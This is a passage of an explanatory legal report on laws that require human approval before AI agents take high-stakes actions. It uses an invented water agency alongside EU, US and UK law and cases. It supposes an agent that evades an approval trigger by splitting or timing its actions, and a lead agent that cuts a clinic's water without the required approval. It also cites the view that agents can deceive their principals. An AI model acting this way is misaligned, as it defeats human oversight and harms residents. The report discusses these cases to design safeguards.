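# Legal gates on high-stakes actions by AI agents

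## What a legal gate on an AI agent is

A legal gate is a legal rule that forbids an action until a stated condition is met, usually that a human has agreed to the action. Requirements for building permits and search warrants are gates. In most countries, police ordinarily may not search a home until a judge has signed a warrant. Legislators wrote nearly all such rules for people, who can read them and be punished for breaking them. Companies and public bodies now hand some of the same actions to software, and lawmakers in Europe and the United States have begun to write gates with AI in mind.

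An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, moving money or operating equipment. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, describes agentic systems as models that "do, not just propose". Typically, the developer, the organisation that builds the system, gives a language model a list of functions known as tools. The model outputs the name of a tool and the values to run it with. An ordinary program runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next step. A model that drafts emails becomes an agent when its operator, the organisation that puts it to work, connects it to a mail account and lets it send them.

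*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) opens with a low-stakes case. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices with the aim of making a profit. Claude found products the staff wanted, but it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version did much better in Anthropic's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a games console. The agent handled many steps of the job competently and then took one that few employees would have taken. Newer models are far more capable, but this pattern still explains why a legislature might want a gate.

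The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats the omission as deliberate, because the Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture. The Act's definition of an AI system covers "varying levels of autonomy", so it includes both agents that need confirmation for each action and agents that need none. Gardhouse and colleagues agree that most agents qualify as AI systems, but most of the Act's duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk, and an agent may not be one of them.

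*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI agent more strictly, as a system that selects and takes actions towards a goal "without a human approving each action". Under that definition, a gate on every action would make the system an adviser rather than an agent, with a long queue of proposals awaiting approval. A workable gate therefore has to apply to only some actions.

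### A water agency and its agent

Suppose a state water agency uses an AI agent to read pressure sensors, demand forecasts and electricity prices and set its pumps for the next day. The agent can also close valves to cut off water to a whole district. This is sometimes right, because a burst main can drain a reservoir in hours, but a mistaken cut-off leaves homes, a clinic and the fire hydrants without water.

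The agency is imaginary, but engineers have built something close to its agent. *AI-Driven Framework for Adaptive Water Network Management with Proof-of-Concept Implementation* (2026), written for Jordan's leaking water networks, describes functions that let an agent close a valve, change a pump's speed or isolate a zone. Critical functions require an operator's approval. Under the rollout plan, the system first alerts staff, then makes recommendations that staff must approve, and finally controls the network autonomously under human oversight. In *WaterAdmin* (2026), language-model agents do the high-level planning, and a separate optimisation model sets the pumps and valves. A rule that applied only to "actions by an AI agent" might miss a cut-off in that design, because the component that closes the valve is not the agent. It is safer to define the gate by the effect on the water supply,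 whichever component causes it.

### The six elements of a gate

An invented rule for the agency might read:

> The agency shall not cut the water supply to a district for more than four hours unless its duty engineer has confirmed that every hospital and clinic there has another source of water, and has approved the cut-off in writing. The agency may isolate a burst main without approval. It shall keep each approval for five years, and shall pay a fine for every cut-off made without a required approval.

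The rule has six elements: the action that triggers it, the person it binds, the person who approves, the standard for approval, the exceptions, and the record and sanction. A drafter can get any of them wrong, and software exploits some mistakes that an engineer with common sense never would.

The trigger here is a cut in supply to a district for more than four hours. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, point out that words alone do not identify an action. They describe an action by its operation, object, content, actor, tool and time. For example, an institution may permit a text as a draft but forbid sending it as a message. They also show that individually permissible steps can be impermissible together. The water agent might lower the pressure at several pumping stations, each time within its permissions, and leave a district dry without issuing a "cut-off" command.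 It might also cut the supply for three hours and fifty minutes, restore it briefly, and cut it again. A trigger that refers to the outcome covers both cases, but it requires someone to predict the outcome before the agent acts.

The trigger also determines how much freedom the agent keeps. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) sorts an agent's possible actions into those it may take alone, those it may only propose until a human approves, and those it may never take. A legal gate creates the second group. For the water agency, routine changes to pump speed would fall in the first group and long cut-offs in the second, while switching off the pressure alarms might belong in the third. Armesto and Kolb observe that institutions already delegate this way, by approving rules instead of every act.

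The rule binds the agency, and the duty engineer gives the approval. The rule should state that the engineer must be human, because an operator short of staff could be tempted to give the role to another AI agent. Anthropic did something similar in the second vending-machine trial, where another AI agent served as "CEO".

The standard for approval is what the approver has to know, check or be free to do before the approval counts. Without one, a click is enough, and people tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. *SB 1011* (2026), on the bill tracker GovBuddy, preserves an earlier text of a Californian bill on AI in energy utilities that had an unusually full standard. Reviewers needed relevant expertise and enough information and time to evaluate the output. They had to be able to refuse without harm to themselves, and no workload or performance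 target could make refusal impractical. Legislators removed these criteria in May 2026 and left the requirements for review to the state's utilities commission.

Exceptions determine who can bypass the gate. The agency may isolate a burst main without approval, so it matters who judges that a main has burst. If the agent's own reading of a pressure sensor is enough, a faulty sensor could lead it to act without human approval. Some gates also include a waiver, which lets an official set the gate aside, for example during a drought emergency.

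The record lets an inspector match each cut-off to an approval, and the sanction gives the agency a reason to make sure every cut-off has one. Ordinary software practice makes this matching hard. *Mandato* (2026), a proposal for signed permissions for agents, argues that developers embed authorisation in application code, where nobody can inspect, sign or revoke it separately from the rest of the code.

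### Four ways to hold back a cut-off

The most familiar way for law to constrain an action is to impose a duty on a person. A statute could require the agency's director to ensure that no long cut-off happens without the engineer's approval. The director would have to carry this out through instructions, staffing and software settings, and the gate would be only as effective as the director's control over the agent.

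The statute could not usefully address the agent itself, because an AI agent lacks legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and bear duties that humans and companies have. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) explains that most legal systems distinguish subjects, which hold rights and duties, from objects, which do not, and finds that AI systems are objects everywhere that law has ruled on the matter. *Operational Agency* (2026) concludes that AI is property, bears no duties and incurs no direct liability. Idaho became the first American state to ban AI personhood in 2022, after a legislator there warned of orangutans with legal rights and trees that own themselves. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026) quotes the resulting statute, which denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed similar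 bans, according to AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood*.

A legislature can give legal personality to something that is not human, as it does with companies, so excluding AI is a choice. Another proposal would impose duties on agents without making them persons. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines this idea of "legal actorship without legal personhood", under which developers would build agents to refuse unlawful instructions. Its main reservation is that nobody can reduce the behaviour of a deep-learning system to fixed rules, unlike that of conventional code. The threat of a fine or prison term also gives a program no reason to comply comparable to the one it gives an official. For now the duty has to fall on someone else, whether that is the agency, its director or the engineer.

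Law can also make an unapproved act invalid. This works well for acts that depend on law for their effect. If the water agent signs a contract for emergency tankers without the approval that a statute requires, a court may treat the contract as void, and no one needs to deter the agent. But invalidity can't undo a physical act such as closing a valve, which cuts off the district's water whether or not the order was valid. It could still apply to the paperwork around the cut-off, such as a reconnection charge or a formal disconnection order.

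A third approach is to require a technical block. The law orders the agency to run its system so that an unapproved command cannot reach the valve. If the agent issues a call to isolate District 7, a gateway between the agent and the valve controller checks for an approval that names that district and that night and carries the duty engineer's digital signature. If there is none, the gateway refuses the call and sends the engineer a request. The gateway is an enforcement point, a place in a computer system where a missing approval can stop an action. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee and interrupt a high-risk system. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says that, for an agent, this takes an enforcement point that "can actually stop a call". *Mandato* adds that the agent must have no route around it.

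Here the gate acts on the software directly, so it works whether or not the agent understands the rule or is deterred by the fine. The law must still address a person, because someone has to build the gateway and keep it running, but that person no longer has to foresee each cut-off. The gateway cannot fully enforce the standard for approval, because it can verify that the engineer signed but not whether the engineer telephoned the clinic.

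Finally, the law can impose liability for the result. The agency may then cut the water supply, but must pay if a patient at the clinic is harmed. Liability is not strictly a gate, because it forbids nothing, but it gives the agency a reason to install its own. National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports that since 1 January 2026, defendants in California who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Blycha and colleagues treat it as an open question whether an organisation that deploys an agent should pay even when it was not at fault. Public bodies may also be harder to hold liable, because many states restrict suits against themselves, and compensation comes too late for people who needed water during a fire.

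The invented rule uses only a duty, backed by a fine. It would also use a block if it forbade the agency to connect its agent to any valve controller that accepts unsigned commands.

### Which gates are law

Prior approval means a human must agree to an action before the agent carries it out. Two-person sign-off requires two people to agree separately, so that neither can authorize the action alone. Mandatory review requires an operator to have a human examine a decision, either before it takes effect or afterwards on request. A shutdown duty requires a developer or operator to keep the technical means of stopping or restricting the system, but does not forbid any particular action.

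Engineers already use similar controls voluntarily. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that most production systems pause the agent for approval, show its results to a person before they become final, or let it run until a risk signal triggers human intervention. The operator can adjust these controls for each task, but a legal gate removes that discretion for the actions it covers.

No country has a comprehensive statute on AI agents, as Forkast's *What is agent compliance* (2026) notes, so existing gates are part of broader laws. The EU AI Act, which is already law, requires human oversight of high-risk systems and generally requires two people to confirm remote biometric identifications. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Since 2018, EU data protection law has given people a right to human intervention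 in certain automated decisions. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, on automated decision-making technology, into law on 14 May 2026, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The American proposals closest to the water agency's case have not become law. California's SB 833 would have required human approval of AI actions in state-run infrastructure, but it stopped in an Assembly committee on 13 August 2026, as GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2025) records. SB 1011 went to the Senate's inactive file in May. Three other proposals are bills in Congress. The AI Kill Switch Act would impose a shutdown duty on large developers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* outlines. The AI Guardrails Act would prohibit AI from using lethal force without human input, as BGR's *This New AI Bill Would Do More Than Just Ban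 Surveilling Americans* (2026) explains. The AI Agent Accountability Act, which MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* covers, relies mainly on liability. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, on consumers' agents and large online platforms, was only a discussion draft when Goodman wrote about it in July 2026.

Governments have also published advice. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, recommends human approval at checkpoints such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, with regular audits of whether the oversight still works. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology* warns critical infrastructure owners that AI models can drift over time and that safety processes can be bypassed. A water agency would not break any law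 merely by ignoring this advice.

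## Delegation chains and who answers for the agent

The invented rule binds the water agency, but an agency acts only through people and machines. Suppose its director puts an operations manager in charge of the pumps. The manager licenses a control system from a software vendor and connects it to the network under a staff account. The system's lead agent plans the night's pumping and passes part of the job to a second AI agent, called a sub-agent. The authority to close a valve has then passed down a delegation chain, a series of grants from the body that the law names to the software that acts. Each grant raises the questions of what it covered, whether the recipient could pass it on, and who answers when something goes wrong.

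### From the agency to its staff

Courts in common-law countries worked out answers for the human links long ago, in the law of agency. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) gives the usual American definition of an agent as a person who acts for someone else, the principal, when both agree that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control. The Restatement is a summary of case law that judges often follow, not a statute. Acts within an agent's authority bind the principal, so a contract that the manager properly signs for the water agency is the agency's contract.

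An agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants done, judging by the principal's words and conduct. Desai and Riedl (2026) give an example in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*. At 3 p.m., a boss hands an assistant a document that must reach an office 250 miles away by 9 a.m. the next day, then picks up the phone before the assistant can ask how to send it. The assistant pays $150 for FedEx, although UPS would have cost $100 and the post $75. The assistant probably had authority to do this because the boss stressed the urgency, didn't specify a method and could expect the assistant to use a common courier. That authority probably wouldn't extend to chartering a plane.

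By the same test, the water agency's manager could infer from an instruction to reduce leakage permission to lower the pressure overnight. The manager could not infer permission to cut off District 7 for six hours without the duty engineer's approval, because the manager knows the rule. The agency could not have authorised the act anyway, since nobody can grant a permission they do not have. A legal gate on the agency therefore limits every later grant in the chain, even if no one writes the limit into the manager's instructions or the software's settings.

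The doctrine of apparent authority protects a third party who reasonably believes, because of something the principal did, that someone may act for the principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares two cases. In the first, a man bought scrap railcars using an email address at the domain of a company called Recovery Express, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express and lost, because a company email address does not show that its holder may buy railcars. If it did, the court observed, the night watchman could bind the company as fully as its president. In the second case, from 1917, Thomas Edison's record company sent an agent to engage singers, with private instructions to promise payment only out of the takings. The agent promised ordinary fees instead, and the company had to honour them because it had put him in a position where singers would expect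 the usual terms.

A company's internal rule that two people must approve every large order may not protect the company against a supplier who had no way of knowing about the rule. A supplier has less excuse for overlooking a gate in a published statute.

Agents can also appoint subagents if the principal has authorised them to. The Restatement, as quoted in *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt 2026), makes the appointing agent responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If the water agency hires an engineering firm to run its night operations and the firm brings in a freelancer, the firm answers to the agency for the freelancer's work. Someone is therefore answerable at every link in a chain of people, though public law sets stricter limits on delegating a power that a statute gives to a named official.

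### From staff to software

The law of agency does not apply to the next link, at least directly, because an agent must be a person. DeMott, the Restatement's chief drafter, explained in 2006 that a computer program can be neither principal nor agent because it has no legal personality. Legally, it is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine, even when it malfunctions in ways that neither its designer nor its user expected.

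The classification expands the water agency's liability in one way and limits it in another. An employer can sometimes escape liability for an employee who was on a "frolic", a personal errand unrelated to the job. According to DeMott, a malfunctioning program gives its user no such excuse. But an employer also generally has to pay for an employee's carelessness on the job, even if the managers did nothing wrong. If a human operator negligently shuts the wrong valve, the injured person need only prove the operator's negligence. Because software cannot be careless in the legal sense, a person injured when the AI agent shuts the valve usually has to prove negligence in a human decision, such as the manager's choice to give the software control of the valves, or else rely on a rule that does not require fault.

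American legislators settled the matter for contracts before language models existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that initiates or answers transactions without an individual's review. Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. DeMott points out that, despite the name, the official commentary treats the electronic agent as a machine and a tool. So if the water agency's software orders emergency tankers from a supplier's ordering system at 3 a.m., the agency may well have bought them. By default, the lack of human review does not by itself undo the contract, and a legislature that wants a different result for some purchases has to say so.

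The comparison with a fax machine treats an AI agent as a programmed machine, a picture Kolt considers out of date because current systems can withhold information and deceive the people they work for. They also exercise discretion. Kolt's example is an instruction to make $1 million on a retail web platform from an investment of $100,000, which leaves open the choice of platform, products, customers and marketing methods. Unlike a fax machine, a human agent given this instruction would have to interpret it reasonably and, in some circumstances, ask the principal for clarification.

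These are good reasons to doubt the analogy, but the legal rule does not depend on it. DeMott's argument rests on the program's lack of legal personality, which greater capability has not changed. Desai and Riedl accept that AI agents raise the classic problems of agency law but still regard the agents as software. They propose using agency law as a list of harms for engineers to design against, instead of relying on incentives and penalties. On this view, engineers should build limits on the software's authority into the interfaces through which it acts.

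The difference between authority and ability matters most at this link. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) defines the authority that a user may lend to an automated proxy as revocable and no wider than the user's own permissions. But the manager's account at the water agency may be able to close every valve in the city, because an emergency could require it, and an AI agent running under that account could close them too. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people are able to use a delegated power for more purposes than they are allowed to. The manager keeps to the allowed purposes through training, judgement and the wish to keep the job, but someone has to write those purposes down for the AI agent.

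Granting AI agents legal personality would not remove the need for an answerable human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the abstract of an article by Shruti Rajagopalan, which reviews two thousand years of non-human legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to companies, Hindu idols and rivers. All of them acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents, by contrast, have the practical power to act but no legal status, and sometimes no identifiable responsible human. The useful step for a gate is to name that human in advance.

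### An airline and its chatbot

The best-known attempt by a company to disclaim responsibility for its software is Air Canada's in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, the chatbot on Air Canada's website indicated that Moffatt could buy a ticket immediately and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. It also linked to the airline's actual policy, which excluded claims after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the reduced fare within the week. The airline admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but refused the refund.

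Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to suggest that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it a remarkable submission. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. The phrase "a separate legal entity" was Rivers's paraphrase, although later accounts, including one quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), attribute it to the airline.

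Moffatt's claim of negligent misrepresentation required proof of more than an inaccurate statement by the chatbot. The airline also had to owe a duty of care and have been negligent in making the statement, and Moffatt had to have reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss as a result. The Civil Resolution Tribunal found the airline negligent for not taking reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02.

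The decision does not bind other courts, and its facts were simple. The delegation chain had one visible link, from a company to its own website. Air Canada gave no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal never had to consider whether an outside supplier had built it or shared the blame. The chatbot only supplied information, and Moffatt made the booking himself. The ruling would make it hard for the water agency to deny responsibility for its AI agent, but it offers little help in dividing the loss between the agency and its vendors.

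### Provider and deployer in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides duties by role. Gardhouse and colleagues distinguish the provider of a general-purpose model, the provider of an AI system built on one, and the deployer, which uses the system under its own authority. If the water agency were in Europe, these would typically be the company behind the language model, the vendor of the control system and the agency itself. For a high-risk system, the system's provider has most of the design duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, ensure the system is appropriately accurate and robust, register it in an EU database and report serious incidents. The deployer has duties related to use, including assigning people to oversee the system.

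A deployer can become a provider under Article 25 of the EU AI Act if it puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market, substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk, or changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The last condition is the easiest to meet with an AI agent, because the operator can change what a general-purpose agent does by giving it a new instruction and connecting it to another system. The Act lists safety components in the supply of water among its high-risk uses. If a water agency bought a general office agent for drafting reports and then connected it to the valves to isolate burst mains, the agency could take on a provider's duties even though it didn't write the software.

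Lawmakers amended Article 25(2) in 2026 to help an organisation in this position. The original provider must supply adequate technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. But it owes none of this if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use. Draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk from the start unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A line of small print would not be enough if the rest of the material indicated that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

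The water agency's legal position thus depends on whether its vendor properly ruled out high-risk uses. If the vendor left them open, it is the provider of a high-risk system and has the duties that go with it. If the vendor properly ruled them out, an agency that connects the agent to its valves becomes the provider, and has no right under the amended article to the vendor's help. This is partly fair, because the agency ignored a clear warning, but it leaves the design duties with the organisation least able to look inside the system.

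### From the lead agent to a sub-agent

Gardhouse and colleagues describe a more general weakness, which they call the many-hands problem. Several companies shape what an AI agent does, so responsibility, control and knowledge are scattered among them. The Act's system of roles depends on downstream organisations being able to manage risks using information from upstream, and the critics doubt that this information will be timely or detailed enough. Some suppliers fall outside the roles altogether. A company that makes a tool for AI agents may be neither a model provider nor a system provider, in which case the Act relies mainly on contracts to make it share information.

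A failure in the water agency's chain can test the criticism. Suppose that one night the lead agent detects a leak and calls on a sub-agent from another vendor to work out which valves to close. The sub-agent uses an old map of the network and returns a sequence that isolates far more than the leaking pipe. The lead agent carries it out, although nobody has asked the duty engineer. District 7 and a clinic with no storage tank lose water for nine hours.

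The second vendor could have known that its map was old. The first vendor has the logs that would show why its lead agent chose this sub-agent and accepted the result. The agency knew about the clinic. Each had information that might have prevented the cut-off, but none had all of it, as the critics predict. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, report similar concerns from a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia. They warn that a supervisor may see only the final output, although the important event happened earlier in a delegated subtask, and that another company may control the necessary logs.

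Agency law would have handled a human version of this better. A contractor who brought in a specialist as a subagent would answer to the water agency for the specialist's mistakes. The lead agent cannot be held to account, so no one bears the responsibility that the Restatement places on the appointing agent unless a contract assigns it. The first vendor's contract may not mention sub-agents that its software selects while running. Under section 14 of the American model law, the two systems may have formed a contract between themselves. The water agency could then have accepted a limit on the second vendor's liability that no one on its staff has read.

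The number of parties involved matters less, however, when enforcing the gate itself. The cut-off lasted nine hours and nobody had approved it. An inspector can establish the breach and impose the fine without knowing which component failed, because the rule binds one named body and defines the trigger by its effect. The AI Act, by contrast, requires a report of a serious incident only once someone can establish a causal link to the AI system, and Gardhouse and colleagues expect that to be difficult when several components interact.

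The criticism does apply to the agency's ability to comply. A duty to keep control is of little use to an organisation that cannot see or override what a vendor's software does. According to Jenkins and colleagues, effective oversight requires the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, the authority to act, and procedures for escalating and correcting problems. The agency can obtain much of this through its purchasing contract, which could forbid the lead agent to pass any valve-related task to outside software without permission, make the first vendor answerable for every sub-agent it calls, and give the agency its own copy of the logs, ideally with a technical record of each delegation. A large utility could probably insist on such terms, but a village waterworks buying a standard product probably could not, so the case for statutory duties on vendors is stronger for such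 buyers. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that a central body such as the EU's AI Office pool the information companies already report, which would help regulators notice a faulty sub-agent in use at many utilities.

### What a claimant must prove in California

Suppose the agency is in California and a patient at the clinic is injured during the cut-off and sues. Assembly Bill 316, now California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, is the source of the rule mentioned earlier that a defendant may not argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. It covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the system, which could include the agency and both vendors. LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0 for the bill.

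The statute removes one defence but creates no new ground for suing. The California Senate Judiciary Committee found no case in which a defendant had won with that defence, and cited Air Canada as one that had tried it. The committee also stressed that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their claims. In an ordinary negligence case, the patient must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that there was a loss to compensate. The invented gate would help the patient show a failure to take reasonable care. American courts often treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence, so the patient could point to the missing approval without explaining how the model reached its decision.

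TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. They feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation or to another party's fault. The Senate responded by amending the bill on 2 September 2025. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025) describes the amendments as clarifying the effect on defences and evidence. The final text allows any other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability. It also allows evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

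Under that last provision, the agency can blame the first vendor for its choice of sub-agent, the first vendor can blame the second for the old map, and both vendors can blame the agency for giving the software control of the valves. None of them should be able to assign a share of the fault to the AI agent itself, which is not a person or, on the natural reading, an entity. The patient may still face three sets of lawyers and a dispute over logs that only the vendors hold. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses also passes on a warning that state and local agencies that use AI could face significant costs.

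Foreseeability is likely to be harder to resolve. *Acting with AI* (2026) explains why tort law, the law of civil wrongs, struggles with AI agents: the user may not have fully chosen the harmful course of action, and the developer may not have specifically foreseen it. A vendor that cannot plead that the agent acted autonomously may still argue that no reasonable company would have anticipated this sequence of valve closures. The technical evidence for the two arguments could be almost identical, but the permitted one puts the company's own conduct at issue. The patient can reply that nobody had to predict the exact sequence to see that software controlling every valve, with no duty engineer to stop it, might one day close the wrong ones.

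## Powers that a statute gives to a named official

A lawsuit over a cut-off settles who pays for the harm, but public law, which governs what officials may do, can first raise the question of whether the right person made the decision. The invented rule gives the approval to the duty engineer. Suppose the agency's software approves a cut-off that the engineer would certainly have approved. District 7 loses its water either way, and under the private law of agency the outcome would depend mostly on whether the agency had authorised the software to act. But a court applying a statute that names an official may hold that nobody has approved the cut-off.

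### A wiretap approved by the wrong person

The US Supreme Court case *United States v. Giordano* (1974) concerned a gate of this kind on human officials. A 1968 federal law required investigators to get a judge's order before tapping a telephone. Before they could apply for the order, the Attorney General, or an Assistant Attorney General he or she had specially designated, had to authorise the application.

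In October 1970, Dominic Giordano sold narcotics to an undercover agent. Eleven days later, a federal prosecutor asked the chief judge in Maryland for a wiretap and attached a letter in which Assistant Attorney General Will Wilson appeared to confirm that he had reviewed the request. Wilson had not reviewed the request or signed the letter. The Attorney General, John Mitchell, was away from Washington and had not seen the request either. His executive assistant, Sol Lindenbaum, had read it, concluded from Mitchell's earlier decisions that Mitchell would approve it, and put Mitchell's initials on the memorandum. According to the government, Mitchell had authorized him to do this. The judge did not know any of this and granted the order on papers that looked complete.

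The government relied on a general statute that lets the Attorney General delegate any function to any other officer, employee or agency of the Justice Department. The US Supreme Court accepted that this is normally allowed, but Congress had listed who could stand in for the Attorney General on wiretaps, and an executive assistant was not on the list. The justices also considered why Congress had kept the list so narrow. The law professor who drafted the underlying bill had told a House committee in 1967 that investigators would sometimes have no time to reach the Attorney General and would have to let those cases go.

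The Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Giordano* (1972), which the Supreme Court upheld, deals more fully with what the judges called the "alter ego theory". On this theory, Lindenbaum was Mitchell's second self, and Mitchell remained responsible. Mitchell had publicly accepted responsibility, but the appeal judges replied that a later Attorney General embarrassed by a wiretap could just as easily disown the assistant who had approved it. They also saw no natural limit to the theory, since anyone inside or outside the department might qualify as an alter ego.

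Lindenbaum predicted Mitchell's decision from a record of earlier ones, much as a trained model would. The prediction may well have been right, since Mitchell personally approved an extension of the same wiretap three weeks later. But the statute required the decision itself, so an accurate prediction was not enough. A system trained on ten years of a duty engineer's approvals would meet the same objection, however accurate it was.

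### Invalidity as a sanction

The wiretap law bars unlawfully intercepted conversations from evidence, and all nine justices agreed that the first set of recordings had to be excluded. They rejected the government's argument that approval by the wrong official was only a statutory error, and held that evidence must be excluded when officials ignore a requirement that "directly and substantially" implements Congress's limits on wiretapping. By five votes to four, they also excluded what investigators heard under the extension, which Mitchell had approved himself, because it was based on the results of the first wiretap.

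The ruling punished nobody, although the wiretap law carries criminal penalties of up to five years in prison. The defendants only had to show that the required approval was missing for the prosecution to lose the evidence it had wanted from the wiretap. They did not have to wait for a prosecutor to charge Lindenbaum or prove that he meant any harm. Anyone who hopes to use the result of a gated act, including the detective preparing the case, therefore has a reason to make sure that the right person has approved it. An operator whose AI agent issues permits or debt notices has the same reason.

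The sanction worked because the government needed a court to accept these recordings. Police who used a wiretap only to decide whom to follow might never have had to defend it. Giordano also had a strong motive to look for the flaw, and a hearing in which to do so. Even so, the approval looked perfect on paper, and it took an affidavit from Lindenbaum himself to reveal the truth. The sanction also deprives the public of evidence of a crime because of a defect that may have made no difference.

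Courts limit that consequence by distinguishing a missing approval from a badly recorded one. In *United States v. Chavez*, decided on the same day, the Attorney General had approved one of the wiretaps, but the papers named Wilson. The US Supreme Court allowed that evidence. The First Circuit (1975) later held that the Attorney General could designate an official by job title rather than by name. By the same logic, an agency can correct an approval log that names the wrong duty engineer, but if no engineer reviewed the action, there was no approval, even if the log names the right engineer.

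### When an official may act through others

British courts allow civil servants to use a minister's statutory powers under the Carltona principle, named after a 1943 case. A civil servant in the Ministry of Works had requisitioned a food factory under a power that belonged, in practice, to the minister. The owner, Carltona Ltd, objected that the minister had never considered the matter. Lord Greene, in the Court of Appeal, held that ministers have too many functions to attend to each one, that responsible officials in their departments normally carry them out, and that in law such an official's decision is the minister's own. The minister answers to Parliament for the decision, and also for giving the work to someone too junior to do it properly.

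This is close to the theory that failed in *Giordano*, and it can also fail in the UK when Parliament has asked for a particular person's judgment. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court quashed Gerry Adams's convictions for trying to escape from detention in Northern Ireland in the 1970s. A junior minister had made the detention order, and the court held that the Secretary of State had to consider each case personally. The detention was unlawful, so trying to escape from it was not the crime Adams had been convicted of. As with the wiretap, a decision by the wrong person invalidated everything that depended on it, in this case more than 40 years later.

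American courts reach similar results through presumptions. The usual authority is *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), from the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. When a statute gives a power to an official or agency, courts presume that subordinates may use it unless there is evidence that Congress wanted otherwise. They presume that outsiders may not use it unless Congress authorised the transfer. In this case, the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators make certain decisions about which parts of their networks large telephone companies had to share with competitors. The court struck this down, partly because accountability becomes less clear when outsiders decide. The commission could still take facts and advice from outsiders if it made the decision itself.

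The law is less clear about how much of the thinking the official must do personally. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", but allowed subordinates to sift and analyse the evidence first. When the dispute returned in 1941, the Court added that courts should not normally probe an official's mental processes. An official can therefore lawfully rely on a summary, and a court will rarely find out whether the official read it.

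### Whether the reasoning reaches software

Lord Greene's point about workload applies to software at least as well as to civil servants, since a program can handle more cases than any department could staff. But his argument also assumed a responsible official. A minister can question a civil servant about a decision, move them to other work or start disciplinary proceedings, and the civil servant knows this when deciding. For software there is only a partial equivalent. The minister can have it tested, corrected or switched off, and can still answer to Parliament for choosing to use it.

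American statutes may not allow even that. The general power to delegate in *Giordano* covers an "officer, employee, or agency" of the department, and a program is none of these. If a vendor runs the model on its own servers, the presumption against delegating to outsiders may also apply. An American agency would be safer treating the output as advice and having an official decide.

One way round the problem is to deny that the software is a delegate. An official who approves a table of fees has, in effect, decided thousands of cases in advance, and a clerk or computer that looks up the fee decides nothing. This argument is convincing for arithmetic but much weaker where the statute gives the official discretion, because public law generally forbids officials to apply a fixed rule so rigidly that they refuse to consider exceptions. A program with fixed rules is likely to do this. A language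 model may respond to the unusual case, but then the official cannot claim to have decided the outcome in advance, and it becomes harder to attribute the judgment to the official as the model exercises more of it.

Section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 expressly allows a computer to make the Secretary of State's benefit decisions, as long as an officer is responsible for the computer's operation. Parliament would not have needed this provision if everyone had been confident that the common-law rule in Carltona already covered machines.

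### A letter that was not a decision

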